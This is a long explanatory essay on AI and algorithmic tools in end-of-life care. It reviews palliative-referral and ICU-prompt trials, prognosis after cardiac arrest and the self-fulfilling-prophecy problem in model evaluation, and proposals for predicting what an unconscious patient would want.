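Some newer systems do more than remind clinicians. In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) tested automatic referral to palliative care, which treats symptoms and supports people with serious illness, often alongside treatment of the disease. The trial included 562 patients with advanced cancer at 15 clinics in Tennessee. The algorithm added up risk factors from a national guideline and didn't predict death. It notified the oncologist, and unless the oncologist opted out within 48 hours, a nurse phoned the patient and offered an appointment.

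Palliative care visits rose from 8.3% of patients to 43.9%. Among patients who died, the share who had cancer drug treatment in their last two weeks fell from 16.1% to 6.5%, though only 20 patients in the trial had such treatment. Quality of life didn't improve and patients didn't feel more heard, but about half of them didn't return the final questionnaires, so a benefit could have gone unnoticed. Survival was the same in both groups.

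Oncologists opted out for only about one patient in ten, and those who didn't respond were counted as agreeing. That default seems acceptable for an appointment, which the patient can decline by phone, as more than a third did. But the software had moved from prompting doctors to something close to entering an order. If withdrawal orders worked the same way, a doctor could end a patient's treatment by failing to read a message.

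Doctors were more resistant to *Palliative Connect*, which used a mortality model to trigger palliative consultations for hospital inpatients. *Recognising dying* (March 2026) reports that consultations rose by 74% and documented care planning by 38%, but the patients' own teams accepted only 57% of the consultations the model triggered. *A novel referral system to optimize timing to specialized palliative care* (October 2026) found no increase in overall referrals (21%, compared with 20% before). Its tool relied on oncologists to fill in a form at each visit.

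A registry entry reproduced on the website Syfrah describes a much larger trial, planned for 48 American hospitals and more than 78,000 inpatients, all with a predicted risk of at least 70% of dying within a year. Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, reviewed 121 studies and found that just 21 had reached prospective use or a clinical workflow. Only eight fully addressed whether the model worked equally well for different groups of patients.

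### Prompts for patients on ventilators

The trial closest to Anna Weiss's situation, *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients* (Courtright, Singh and colleagues, 2025), tested prompts in the electronic record. University of Pennsylvania researchers led the trial, which covered 3,500 hospital encounters between 2018 and 2020 in 17 intensive care units at 10 North Carolina hospitals. It used no AI model. A simple rule selected patients who had a serious chronic illness and had spent at least 48 hours on a ventilator. Weiss, with her lung disease, would have qualified on about her third day.

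One prompt asked the clinician to record a prediction of whether the patient would be alive in six months and in what functional state. The other asked whether anyone had offered the patient or family comfort-focused care and, if not, why not. Units used either prompt, both or neither. Weiss's doctor could have answered the second by typing that the team and Clara had agreed to treat until day five.

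Clinicians completed 75% of the prompts. The main outcome was length of hospital stay, and the researchers counted a death as a very long stay so that earlier deaths wouldn't make a unit look efficient. None of the prompts changed this outcome. Hospital mortality was 35.7% overall and didn't differ between groups either.

Two of the 22 secondary outcomes changed. In the group with the comfort question, 10.9% of patients went to hospice, compared with 7.3% under usual care, a difference of six percentage points after adjustment. With both prompts, 8.9% went to hospice and the adjusted difference was also six points, though the uncertainty range extended to zero. Comfort-care orders also came earlier with the comfort question alone, after 3.6 days instead of 4.5. The other 20 outcomes, which included further measures of hospital use and end-of-life care, showed no effect.

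With 22 outcomes, chance alone would produce about one false positive. Katherine Courtright accepted this as a fair criticism in Smith's podcast episode *Nudges for Prognosis and Comfort Care in the ICU*, but argued that a question about comfort care could plausibly lead to more comfort care. Courtright also said that comfort-care orders came earlier but the share of patients who received them hadn't risen, which suggests that the prompt brought forward decisions that were coming anyway. That is the more reassuring reading, though deciding a day earlier matters if some of those patients would have improved during that day.

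The prognosis prompt alone did not change any outcome. This surprised the researchers, who had based the prompt on a simulation in which doctors who thought about prognosis became more willing to offer comfort care.

### Better estimates, same choices

A small experiment with oncologists suggests the same thing. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) showed 51 American oncologists three invented patients with advanced lung cancer. The oncologists estimated how long each patient would live and said whether they would discuss care planning or refer the patient to palliative care. Then they saw one sentence from a hypothetical algorithm and answered again.

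The share of accurate estimates (within a third of a benchmark) rose from 54.9% to 75.8%. Accuracy depended heavily on the format. It rose to 82.3% with a range in months and to 88.2% with a range plus a comparison with the doctor's other patients, but was 56.8% with the comparison alone. Doctors changed only 1.3% of their recommendations on care planning and 0.7% of those on palliative care.

Both results have limitations. The researchers centred the algorithm's range on the benchmark, so a doctor who simply copied it scored as accurate, and the experiment can't distinguish good judgement from automation bias. The oncologists' recommendations were also unlikely to change much. For the patient with the worst prognosis, 98% already recommended care planning. Only 65% did for the patient with the best prognosis, but hearing that she would probably live for three years was unlikely to persuade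 the rest.

Still, in this experiment and the ventilator trial, a prognosis alone changed little. The larger effects came from a text message on the day, a question that required a reason, or a referral that went ahead unless someone stopped it. If that pattern holds, the people who write the message have more influence than the model's developers.

### Whether a prompt is neutral

Defenders of these alerts say that hospitals already push patients toward full treatment. Patients in intensive care stay there and keep getting it unless someone intervenes, and busy clinicians put off the conversation that might change this. Scott Halpern, one of the ventilator trial's investigators, told Smith that "there's no option to not nudge" in many situations, so it is better to choose the nudges deliberately. Jaspal Singh, who ran the trial's hospital sites, found that it hadn't occurred to many clinicians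 to offer comfort care. Defenders argue that the alert prompts a conversation patients were missing and leaves them free to ask for full treatment.

In the Penn follow-up trial, 62% of the patients who answered the questionnaire were willing to go through "everything" to potentially live longer. A neutral prompt should sometimes lead to more treatment, when a doctor has wrongly assumed that a patient wants less. Yet Takvorian and colleagues counted chemotherapy and hospital admissions near death as "aggressive" care, and the other trials tracked similar measures. Halpern said that length of stay appealed as an outcome partly because hospital executives want beds free for new patients, although the investigators have since rejected it as too noisy. Physician's Weekly reports a later analysis that linked the Penn conversations to lower health spending. None of this shows that anyone lost treatment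 they wanted, but the Penn trials and the ventilator trial couldn't have detected such a loss because they didn't measure whether patients got the care they had asked for.

A deeper difficulty is that a conversation may influence what the patient wants as well as reveal it. Halpern and colleagues gave patients advance directives with either comfort or life extension already selected, and the preselected option substantially shifted patients' choices. When the researchers explained this and offered them a chance to change, almost none did. People who haven't settled their views can be swayed by whichever option the form or the doctor puts first.

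So the prompts steer at least a little. That is probably acceptable for a clinic conversation, because the patient can disagree on the spot or change her mind later. The comfort question is harder to defend as it stands, because clinicians are asked for a reason only when they haven't offered comfort care. Adding a question about what the patient or family had asked for would take a few seconds and would also help identify patients who wanted more treatment. The concern about steering will apply more strongly to chatbots that hold the conversation themselves.

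The score can also remain visible after the conversation it was meant to prompt. According to Gensheimer and colleagues, Epic's index can appear as a column on any clinician's patient list. A doctor deciding about Weiss's ventilator could therefore see a number that Epic meant for planning conversations, and could help make the prediction come true by withdrawing the ventilator early. Manz and colleagues describe Penn's dashboard as listing names, earlier conversations and a box to decline the reminder. They mention no percentages, and a list without them would be much harder to mistake for a prognosis.

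## Predicting recovery after cardiac arrest

A patient resuscitated from a cardiac arrest is often in a coma and, unlike most patients whose mortality alert prompts a conversation in a cancer clinic, cannot discuss the prognosis. The brain has gone without oxygen, and at first nobody can tell how much of it will recover. A forecast of poor recovery can lead to the withdrawal of life support within days. *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025* (Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues, 2025) attributes to brain injury about two-thirds of hospital deaths among patients who reach intensive care in a coma after an arrest outside hospital. In a minority of these deaths the whole brain has stopped working, but most follow the withdrawal of treatment because doctors expected severe disability at best.

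The brain stem, which controls breathing, withstands a lack of oxygen better than the parts of the brain that support consciousness. A patient may therefore start to breathe unaided while still unconscious, and may live on in that state. Some clinicians call the period before unaided breathing returns the "window of opportunity for death", and Nolan and colleagues warn that it can pressure families and doctors into deciding too early.

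The definition of a poor outcome is partly a value judgement. Most studies use a five-point scale, on which 1 and 2 mean little or no disability, 3 means severe disability, 4 means a vegetative state and 5 means death. Most researchers counted 3 as a good outcome until 2006, but nearly all now count it as poor. A model trained on the newer definition therefore puts a conscious person who needs daily help in the same category as someone who died.

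### What the guidelines require

Under the European guideline, doctors wait until at least 72 hours after the heart restarts, then predict outcomes only for patients who still aren't awake and following commands. Sedatives must have worn off by then, so doctors usually stop them at least 24 hours beforehand, or earlier if the kidneys or liver are failing. They then look for six signs, and a poor outcome is likely if two or more are present.

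| Sign of a poor outcome | When it counts | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils don't react to light and eyes don't blink when touched | From 72 hours | Sedatives |
| Electrical pulses at the wrist produce no response in the brain's cortex on either side | From 24 hours | Electrical noise from muscles |
| The EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, is almost flat or alternates between flat stretches and bursts | After 24 hours | Sedatives |
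| High blood levels of neuron-specific enolase, an enzyme that damaged nerve cells release | At 48 or 72 hours | Damaged red blood cells, which also release it |
| Continuous jerking of the whole body for at least 30 minutes | Within 72 hours | Inconsistent definitions |
| Widespread injury on a CT or MRI scan | Depends on the scan | No standard way to measure it |

The American Heart Association's *Part 11* (2025) also combines several tests but counts the 72 hours from when the patient's temperature is normal and sedation has stopped. For patients cooled to protect the brain, this typically means waiting at least five days after the arrest. The same patient could therefore receive a prognosis on day three in one hospital but not until day five in another. *Part 11* accepts the wrist test only from 48 hours. It also allows a newer blood marker, neurofilament light chain, which the European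 guideline rejects for now because researchers haven't found consistent thresholds. Germany's neurology society requires three signs, according to *A Critical Review on Misleading Evidence in Cardiac Arrest Trials* (2026).

The international resuscitation committee ILCOR (2026) strongly recommends combining tests because no single test is specific enough, but it rates the certainty of the evidence as very low.

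The most important measure of a test used to decide whether to withdraw life support is its false-positive rate, the share of patients capable of recovery whom it wrongly marks as hopeless. In three studies with 1,791 patients, the 2021 version of the European rule, which also required two signs, made no such errors, but the margin of uncertainty included rates of up to 3.7%. When researchers asked 640 health professionals what rate they would accept before withdrawing treatment, about half said 0.1%. To show that a rule is that safe, researchers would need to find no errors among roughly 3,000 patients who recover, far more than these studies contained.

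The 2021 rule also left almost half of patients in neither category, and 21% of those recovered. The 2025 version therefore adds signs of a good outcome, such as a continuous EEG or pulling away from a painful stimulus. Of patients with at least one good sign and no agreement among the bad ones, more than 60% were doing well after six months. In one study, 104 patients had conflicting signs, with one bad sign and at least one good one, and 33 of them recovered, so a doctor who looked only at the bad sign would have been wrong about roughly a third of them.

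### Software that reads the tests

Neither guideline mentions AI in its section on prognosis, but both discuss automated measurement, and there is a good case for it. In a study of 845 patients, staff at each hospital read the EEGs themselves, and 7% of the patients who went on to do well had the worst patterns. Studies with expert readers usually report far fewer errors. A program would at least apply the same definition everywhere. Nolan and colleagues report that, in a few studies, programs measured brain swelling on CT scans about as accurately as people did, or better. For automated EEG analysis, they want prospective studies in several hospitals first.

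One such device, the pupillometer, is already in use. It shines a standard light into the eye and measures the reaction, and it can detect movements too small for a doctor to see with a penlight, so fewer reactive pupils are recorded as unreactive. A proprietary formula turns the measurements into an index, with 3 or more counting as normal. In three studies, the cut-off that produced no false positives ranged from 2.0 to 3.14. A reading of 2.5 would therefore have indicated a hopeless case under one study's cut-off and an uncertain one under another's.

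More ambitious models predict the outcome directly. In 2023, the George B. Moody PhysioNet Challenge, an annual contest in medical data analysis, asked teams to predict outcomes from EEGs and basic clinical information. The data covered 1,020 comatose patients at seven American and European hospitals, and the organisers tested the models on patients whose records they had withheld. A model's score was the share of poor outcomes it correctly identified while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of the patients who recovered. The best entry scored about 79%, but a 5% false-positive limit is fifty times the rate that half of the surveyed professionals would accept. Doctors at these hospitals also withdraw treatment, so some of the poor outcomes the models learned to predict will have been deaths after withdrawal.

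### How a wrong forecast produces a correct record

Suppose a hospital uses a program that flags some comatose patients as hopeless. It flags 100, of whom 20 would recover if doctors kept treating them. Doctors stop treatment in 90, who all die. If the other 10 are typical of the group, 2 of them recover, which means 18 of the patients who died would have recovered with treatment. Those 18 deaths are recorded as correct predictions. The hospital's records therefore show 98 poor outcomes among the 100 flagged patients, and the flag appears to be right 98% of the time when the true figure is 80%.

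The effect on other measures depends on the patients the program didn't flag. Suppose there are also 100 of them, doctors treat them all, and 70 recover.

| | If all were treated | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who recover | 20 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who recover | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Flags that are right | 80% | 98% |
| False-positive rate | 22% | 3% |
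| Discrimination | 75% | 87% |

Discrimination is the same pairwise measure as in the test of Epic's index, here with ties counting as half. It rises because the flagged patients now do even worse than the others. If doctors had stopped treatment in all 100 flagged patients, the flag would have looked perfect, so its apparent accuracy depends partly on how consistently doctors act on it.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved mathematically that this can happen to models that were accurate to begin with. Imagine that the program had correctly given the first group a 20% chance of recovery and the second a 70% chance, without calling anyone hopeless. Doctors might still have decided that 20% was too low and stopped treatment. The program would go on separating the two groups well, or even better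 than before, while its use harmed the first group. A hospital that checked only discrimination after installing the program would see no reason to remove it.

Checking calibration would reveal more. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 20% chance, about 20% recover. After the doctors changed their practice, only 2% do, and somebody comparing forecasts with outcomes could notice the gap. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also showed that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment can't have changed the outcomes of the groups it distinguishes, so it hasn't helped anyone through better treatment decisions. It is therefore strange to require that a program meant to improve care stay calibrated. If the supplier updates the model with the hospital's recent records as part of routine maintenance, the model will learn to predict a 2% chance for the first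 group, and the gap between forecasts and outcomes will disappear.

The theorem shows that such harm is possible, but how often it occurs depends on how doctors use the forecast. The conditions for it are common in this field. A 2013 review cited by Nolan and colleagues classified 64 of 73 studies of prognosis after cardiac arrest as at risk of self-fulfilling prophecy, because the treating doctors knew the test results and could act on them.

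### The forecast a family needs

The recorded 2% is the chance of recovery under the hospital's usual practice, which includes stopping treatment in most such patients. A family deciding whether to continue needs to know the chance of recovery if treatment goes on, which is 20%. A screen that shows only "probability of recovery" leaves the reader to guess which of these it means.

In *Sliding doors at the bedside*, Vergano, Craxì and colleagues (2026) call results of this kind conditional outcomes, because they depend both on the disease and on a treatment choice based on somebody's values. Their invented patient, Elizabeth, has advanced motor neuron disease and arrives at hospital unconscious because her breathing is failing. She would die with comfort care alone, but with a breathing tube she would probably survive and spend the rest of her life on a ventilator. The team instead tries a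 ventilator mask for a short time. She wakes, shakes her head at the idea of a tube, and dies peacefully the next day after the team removes the mask. No single estimate of her survival could have been right when she arrived, because it depended on a decision nobody had yet made.

After a cardiac arrest, doctors can seldom wake the patient to ask what they want, so the forecast has more influence on the decision. It also matters more that the forecast states what treatment it assumes, for example by giving the chance of regaining consciousness if full treatment continues for two more weeks. That chance is hard to estimate because nobody knows whether patients whose treatment stopped would have woken up.

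### How many might have recovered

In 2016, Jonathan Elmer, an emergency and intensive care doctor in Pittsburgh, and other researchers tried to estimate how many deaths result from withdrawing treatment early. They compared patients whose treatment had stopped within 72 hours because of a poor neurological prognosis with similar patients whose treatment continued. If their results held nationally, early withdrawal might account for about 2,300 American deaths a year, including nearly 1,500 people who could have had a functional recovery. The researchers could only match patients on what the records contained, so the estimate is too high if doctors stopped treatment because of signs they saw at the bedside but never wrote down.

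Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, used expert judgement instead. Of 2,391 comatose patients treated at one centre between 2010 and 2022, 1,431 had died in ways that left their potential for recovery uncertain. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 867 of them because of the neurological outlook. The other 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the researchers included them because doctors might have held back some treatments. Groups of three or four specialists, drawn from a panel of 38, reviewed each case by video, with the original scans and EEGs. Each specialist then independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

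In 913 cases (64%), at least one specialist put the chance of recovery at 1% or more. All of them did so in 227 cases, and in 518 they all put it below 1%. If each of the 913 patients had exactly a 1% chance, about nine would have recovered, so the 64% is not the share who could have been saved. Some had better prospects, but at least one specialist saw a 10% chance or more in only 203 cases, and all of them did in just 18. The disagreement is at least as worrying as the numbers. In nearly half of all cases, specialists looking at the same evidence disagreed about whether the chance reached 1%, so whether a family thought there was any hope could have depended on who was on duty.

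Adding more reviewers wouldn't fix a possible bias in this method. The specialists knew that the patients had died, and they had trained in a system where patients with bad signs usually die after withdrawal, so the self-fulfilling prophecy may have shaped their judgment too. Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing their outcomes, and no specialist gave any of them a 25% or lower chance of recovery. That is reassuring about obvious cases, but it can't show whether an estimate of 1% should have been 5%.

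Better evidence comes from places where doctors rarely withdraw treatment. In a South Korean registry, they had done so in only 12 patients (0.9%), so most patients had a chance to show whether they would recover. The 2021 European two-sign rule made no false-positive errors there, with an upper limit of 3.4% on the false-positive rate. This is the best support for the rule, and it suggests that decisions made too early or on weaker grounds are more dangerous than the rule itself. The proof is incomplete because doctors who expect a patient to die may treat less intensively even if they never withdraw treatment.

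In these places, continuing life support also leaves some survivors in a vegetative state. In an Italian study, 61 of 195 survivors (31%) were in this state six months later, compared with 1 of 243 in a northern European study where withdrawal was common. Many people would regard this outcome as worse than death. A rule that never allowed withdrawal from a patient who would have recovered would leave more people in this state.

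### What the remedies cost

Waiting is the simplest remedy, but hospitals often don't wait. In the Pittsburgh data, the median time from arrest to withdrawal for neurological reasons was 76 hours, and a quarter of these withdrawals happened within 37 hours. Across nine American hospitals, the rate of early withdrawal ranged from 20% to 60% and was lower where doctors consulted neurologists more often. Some early decisions are justified, for instance when the patient had clearly refused such treatment or when other organs are failing beyond repair. In other cases, a program could help by withholding its forecast until the sedatives have cleared and the waiting period is over.

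Even 72 hours is too short for some patients. In three studies, between 22% and 34% woke more than 48 hours after sedation stopped, and most of them recovered well. The last woke on day 23. But each extra week prolongs the family's wait and the invasive treatment of a patient who may never benefit. The patient may also begin to breathe unaided, in which case stopping the ventilator would no longer end their life. The family might then face a decision about tube feeding, which many people find harder.

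Hiding a test result from the treating doctors stops them from acting on it, so researchers can see how well it predicts recovery. This works for blood markers, because a laboratory can store the samples and analyse them later. It doesn't work for the bedside examination, and hiding an EEG or a brain scan would be unethical because either might reveal seizures or dangerous pressure that doctors could treat. Hiding results also disadvantages patients in the study, whose families decide without information that might have helped them. Some bias remains even then, because if the hidden marker tends to be high in patients whose visible tests look bad, doctors will still withdraw treatment from many patients with high levels.

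A developer could instead train a model only on patients whose treatment continued. This avoids labelling a death after withdrawal as a natural one, but it leaves out most of the patients whose doctors were pessimistic, who are the ones a hospital would want the forecast for. The model would also be hard to apply, since nobody knows on the first day whether a new patient's treatment will continue. Data from South Korea or Italy would help if the patients and their care are similar enough. Those data exist because some people there lived on in states they might not have wanted, and it would be wrong for a hospital to create more by continuing to treat patients against their wishes.

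Elmer and colleagues suggest using expert estimates in models to fill the gap. Specialists spent 1,032 hours reviewing one hospital's patients to produce such estimates, and a model trained on them would reproduce any pessimism the specialists had acquired. Using the range from the least to the most hopeful estimate, rather than an average, would at least preserve the specialists' disagreement.

A program built on the European approach should be able to return "undetermined" and recommend retesting in a few days, even if it does so for a large share of patients. Stating uncertainty openly costs the least money, but relatives who want to know whether to prepare for a death will find it painful, and doctors may be tempted to sound surer than they are. Doctors also don't always wait when the prognosis is uncertain. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic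 Coma Patients* (2023) found in a German hospital's records that doctors limited treatment early in about a third of patients whose prognosis was indeterminate.

Some of those decisions may have been right. The European guideline recommends that doctors keep the forecast separate from the decision to withdraw, because that decision also depends on age, other illnesses and above all the patient's wishes. A wife who knows that her husband would have refused a life of severe disability may reasonably choose to stop treatment even if he has a 20% chance of recovery. She can't make that choice if the doctor, relying on a program trained on earlier withdrawals, tells her that his chance is 2%.

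## Programs that predict what an unconscious patient would want

According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack capacity when doctors need a major decision from them. The share is far higher in intensive care, and few of these patients have left instructions. Most relatives therefore have to guess what the patient would want. For nearly twenty years, some ethicists have argued that a program could guess better, or at least help relatives guess.

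### How often relatives guess right

An unconscious patient can't confirm a surrogate's prediction, so researchers test surrogates on hypothetical situations. In one study, people who could still answer for themselves were asked to imagine that a stroke had left them in a coma, on a ventilator and unlikely to wake. They said whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stopped, and each person's surrogate separately predicted the answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on a review of 16 such studies, which put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin, and several studies found that doctors did worse.

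Discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy in that review, but the evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists two small studies in which surrogates were more accurate if they had discussed the patient's preferences or heard the patient talk about values. Across all the studies it covers, agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

These percentages depend heavily on the question. In a national survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of 1,311 American adults wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Someone who predicted that every patient would refuse life support in that situation would be right three times out of four without knowing anything about the patients.

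### Predicting from people like the patient

Shalowitz and colleagues built a first predictor on much the same principle. Its single rule was that patients want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise don't. In the scenarios where the researchers could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule matched patients' answers in 78.5% of cases and surrogates did in 78.4%. Both figures were above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

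Despite the tie, the rule is always wrong about people who disagree with the majority, such as someone who would want treatment even in a permanent coma. A relative may know that this person is an exception. The rule also requires an estimate of whether the chance of recovery reaches 1%. Specialists in the Pittsburgh cardiac arrest study often disagreed about this, so the prediction could depend on who supplied the estimate.

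The ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into the patient preference predictor. It would start from a large survey in which people give their age, gender and other details and say what treatment they would want in various situations. When a patient can't speak for herself, the doctor would enter her details and condition, and the program would estimate from similar people's answers how likely she is to want the treatment. The Dutch system mentioned earlier works in a similar way but reports what doctors would do. For Anna Weiss, the predictor might estimate that 70% of women like her would refuse further ventilation if it led to a nursing home. Her doctor and her daughter Clara would consider the figure together, though Shalowitz and colleagues also raised the more radical possibility of using a prediction in place of the surrogate.

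### A model of one person

Critics object that a prediction from other women's answers ignores Weiss's own reasons, even if it is accurate. To meet this objection, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a language model on data about the patient herself. Developers would fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised collection of text that could include her emails, health records, social media posts, answers to questionnaires about treatment, and purchasing history. The model would estimate which treatment she would want, how strongly and with what certainty, and how far she would want her family involved. Her surrogate and doctors would use the result, ideally with permission she had given in advance.

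Earp and colleagues give the example of S, a woman of 26 in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A population predictor might find that most young women like S would refuse further tube feeding, while a model trained on S's own writing might indicate that she would want it. They think such a model need only be somewhat more accurate than surrogates, whose accuracy they describe as close to chance. The review put surrogates' accuracy higher, at 68%.

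*Proposing a Better AI‐Powered Solution to Predict Patients' Preferences* argues that a personalised model is either unnecessary or unhelpful. If Weiss's emails contain good evidence of her wishes, Clara and the doctor can read them. An example from the model's defenders tends to support this. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that justifies its prediction by citing an email from 1990, in which a man named John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father was after a stroke. Anyone deciding for John would want to read that email, and would then have little use for the model's estimate. But someone would first have to find the email, and no relative can read decades of correspondence in a few days.

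### Searching recordings and digital traces

A search tool might be enough to find out what an unconscious patient would want. In 2024 Teva Brender, a hospital doctor in San Francisco, and two colleagues proposed that AI could help surrogates when a patient has left no directive. *Artificial intelligence in end-of-life decision-making processes* (Furlan, Zamperetti and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. In one, a program searches recordings of the patient's earlier conversations with doctors for end-of-life preferences. In the other, it assembles a "social portrait" from purchases, social media activity and other digital traces. Surrogates and doctors would consult the result.

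The recordings look more promising because a patient talking to her lung specialist about her own illness is at least discussing the right subject. The conversations that mortality alerts prompt in cancer clinics would also be obvious material. *Should an AI copy of you help decide* (Belanger, 2025), a feature for Ars Technica, reports Brender's suggestion that such systems could be a "launchpad" for discussion, but also the worry that they may be redundant, since a good clinician already asks the family who the patient was and what gave their life meaning.

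### What researchers have built and tested

Belanger and *Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues, 2025) both report that no hospital had adopted a preference predictor by October 2025. Since then, nobody appears to have used one to guide a real withdrawal of life support. As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not completed or formally tested a detailed prototype of their own.

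The most direct test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The researchers trained one model on demographic details, another on data that health records usually contain, and a third on richer information about preferences. All three predicted people's resuscitation preferences more accurately than their partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. That is less than three percentage points above the accuracy of surrogates in the older review, who answered different questions. Georg Starke, who co-wrote the study, told Belanger that a prediction drawn from demographic patterns outside a person's control doesn't necessarily reflect an autonomous choice. Starke's team opposes replacing surrogates with these models.

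Language models have reached similar figures. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports that GPT-4, released in 2023, predicted treatment choices with 70.5% accuracy after seeing sample answers. In another experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Newer models may well do better. But *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* cautions that earlier results of around 70% came from data in which preferences were very similar, which leaves open whether a model can identify a person whose preferences differ.

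Earp and colleagues place more hope in work at Stanford and Google DeepMind, where researchers simulated 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later, so their actual accuracy was below 85%. If people repeat 80% of their own answers, for example, such a simulation gets 68% right, the same score as the surrogates. The survey covered general attitudes, and choices about life support may be harder to predict.

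At Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, the University of Washington researcher Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad is developing models that use data the hospital already collects, including injury severity, medical history and earlier treatment choices. When Belanger reported on the project in October 2025, it was still in its conceptual phase and had enrolled no patients. Ahmad hopes to predict preferences correctly about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as surrogates do. He plans to check the predictions with patients who recover, which leaves out those who die. Emily Moin, an intensive care doctor in Pennsylvania, points out that some patients change their minds after life-saving treatment because they now know what it involves. Their answers after recovery may differ from what they would have said before treatment.

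Accuracy figures also count two very different errors as the same: withdrawing treatment from a patient who would want it, and continuing it for one who would refuse. Suppose that 75 of 100 patients would refuse treatment and 25 would want it. A program that predicts refusal for everyone is right 75 times, but if doctors follow it, the 25 patients who wanted treatment will die. Relatives who are right only 70 times might wrongly refuse treatment for 10 patients and wrongly accept it for 20. In that case, a hospital that chose the program for its higher accuracy would have 15 more deaths against patients' wishes.

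### The Italian committee's objections

Furlan and colleagues wrote for the ethics committee of SIAARTI, the Italian society for anaesthesia and intensive care. The committee wants Brender's proposal rejected "in its current form". In April 2026, Earp and colleagues published replies to earlier critics, who had raised most of the same objections.

The committee doubts that health systems can keep recordings of such private conversations secure for years. Earp and colleagues reply that patients can consent to sharing their data, and that a hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending anything to a company. Running the model locally removes one risk, but the hospital still has to protect the recordings.

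Patients may also speak less freely if they know that strangers may later review the conversation. Earp and colleagues answer that doctors would record only after a detailed discussion and explicit consent, but consent doesn't solve this problem. Weiss might agree to a recording for Clara's sake and then avoid saying that she is afraid of becoming a burden to her, because Clara would probably hear it.

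Furlan and colleagues also stress that people's preferences change, and that the choices people make about imagined situations often differ from those they make when they are ill. R. Sean Morrison, a palliative care doctor, told Belanger that better prediction can't fix this. The defenders respond that old directives and relatives' memories have the same weakness, and that a model could include material from the patient's last few weeks. Their reply is fair if the alternative is a directive written ten years earlier.

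But collecting the material can change what people want. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make care decisions for them over five scenarios, and nine revised at least one preference during the process. One lowered the ratings for both pain and cost from 5 to 1 after the fourth scenario, explaining that resuscitation would be burdensome. The researchers concluded that the participants and the agent influenced each other. The scenarios may have helped people work out what they really thought, but they could also steer people, as the preselected options on advance directives did, in which case the program would be predicting preferences it had helped to create.

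The social portrait is the weakest part of Brender's proposal. The committee notes that people buy things and join online groups for many reasons, and that recommendation algorithms prompt some of that behaviour. Earp and colleagues point to evidence that some people express themselves more honestly online, but they also suggest using interviews, questionnaires and health records instead. The committee also fears that, even with good recordings, a program could give too little weight to the one conversation in which a patient made a clear request, because it differs from all the others.

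The committee's remaining concern is that doctors will rely on a program in place of a relationship. Many already lack the training and time for conversations about dying, and they may spend even less time on them if a program seems to supply the answer. Earp and colleagues want their model to supplement these conversations, but whether it does will probably depend more on staffing than on the software. Moin imagines a relative who is reluctant to talk and a doctor who has 24 critically ill patients to see that day, and suspects that everyone involved might settle for the prediction. The committee calls its position provisional and says that any future use would need clear accountability, auditing and oversight.

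### Whether the prediction answers the right question

Ferrario and colleagues have a different explanation for why hospitals don't use these programs. They argue that designers have been building elaborate copies of advance directives, which produce a few general preferences and apply them regardless of the setting, the time available or the people involved. They call this the "substitutive design fallacy" and say that a predictor must also be clinically relevant. Their case study is neurological intensive care, where doctors and families must make urgent decisions after severe brain injuries.

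The Swiss models, for example, predict only whether somebody would want resuscitation. Robert Truog, a bioethicist whom Belanger interviewed, has written that the real answer is almost always "it depends". On day five, Weiss's team needs to know whether she would accept another week on the ventilator for a small chance of living in a nursing home, and knowing her general preference for or against ventilators wouldn't be enough to answer that.

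Ferrario and colleagues go further and deny that the technical and ethical problems explain the lack of adoption. That seems too strong, because nobody had published a working machine-learning predictor until 2025, and predictions about the right question are still dangerous if a third of them are wrong.

### When the prediction contradicts the family

Suppose Weiss had agreed to a personalised model. On day five it predicts that she would refuse further treatment, but Clara believes her mother would want to continue. How much the prediction should count depends on how accurate the model and Clara each are. The table assumes that Clara is right 68% of the time, that her errors and the model's are unrelated, and that, before considering either's judgement, Weiss was equally likely to want treatment or refuse it.

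| Model's accuracy | Chance that both are right when they agree | Chance that the model is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 83% | 52% |
| 85% | 92% | 73% |

When the prediction of a model as accurate as today's best differs from Clara's view, the two are about equally likely to be right. Even the 85% model would be wrong in more than a quarter of disagreements. Agreement is more informative, and it might spare Clara some of the doubt that surrogates often live with afterwards. But it is informative only if Clara forms her view independently, so the doctor should ask what she thinks before showing her the prediction.

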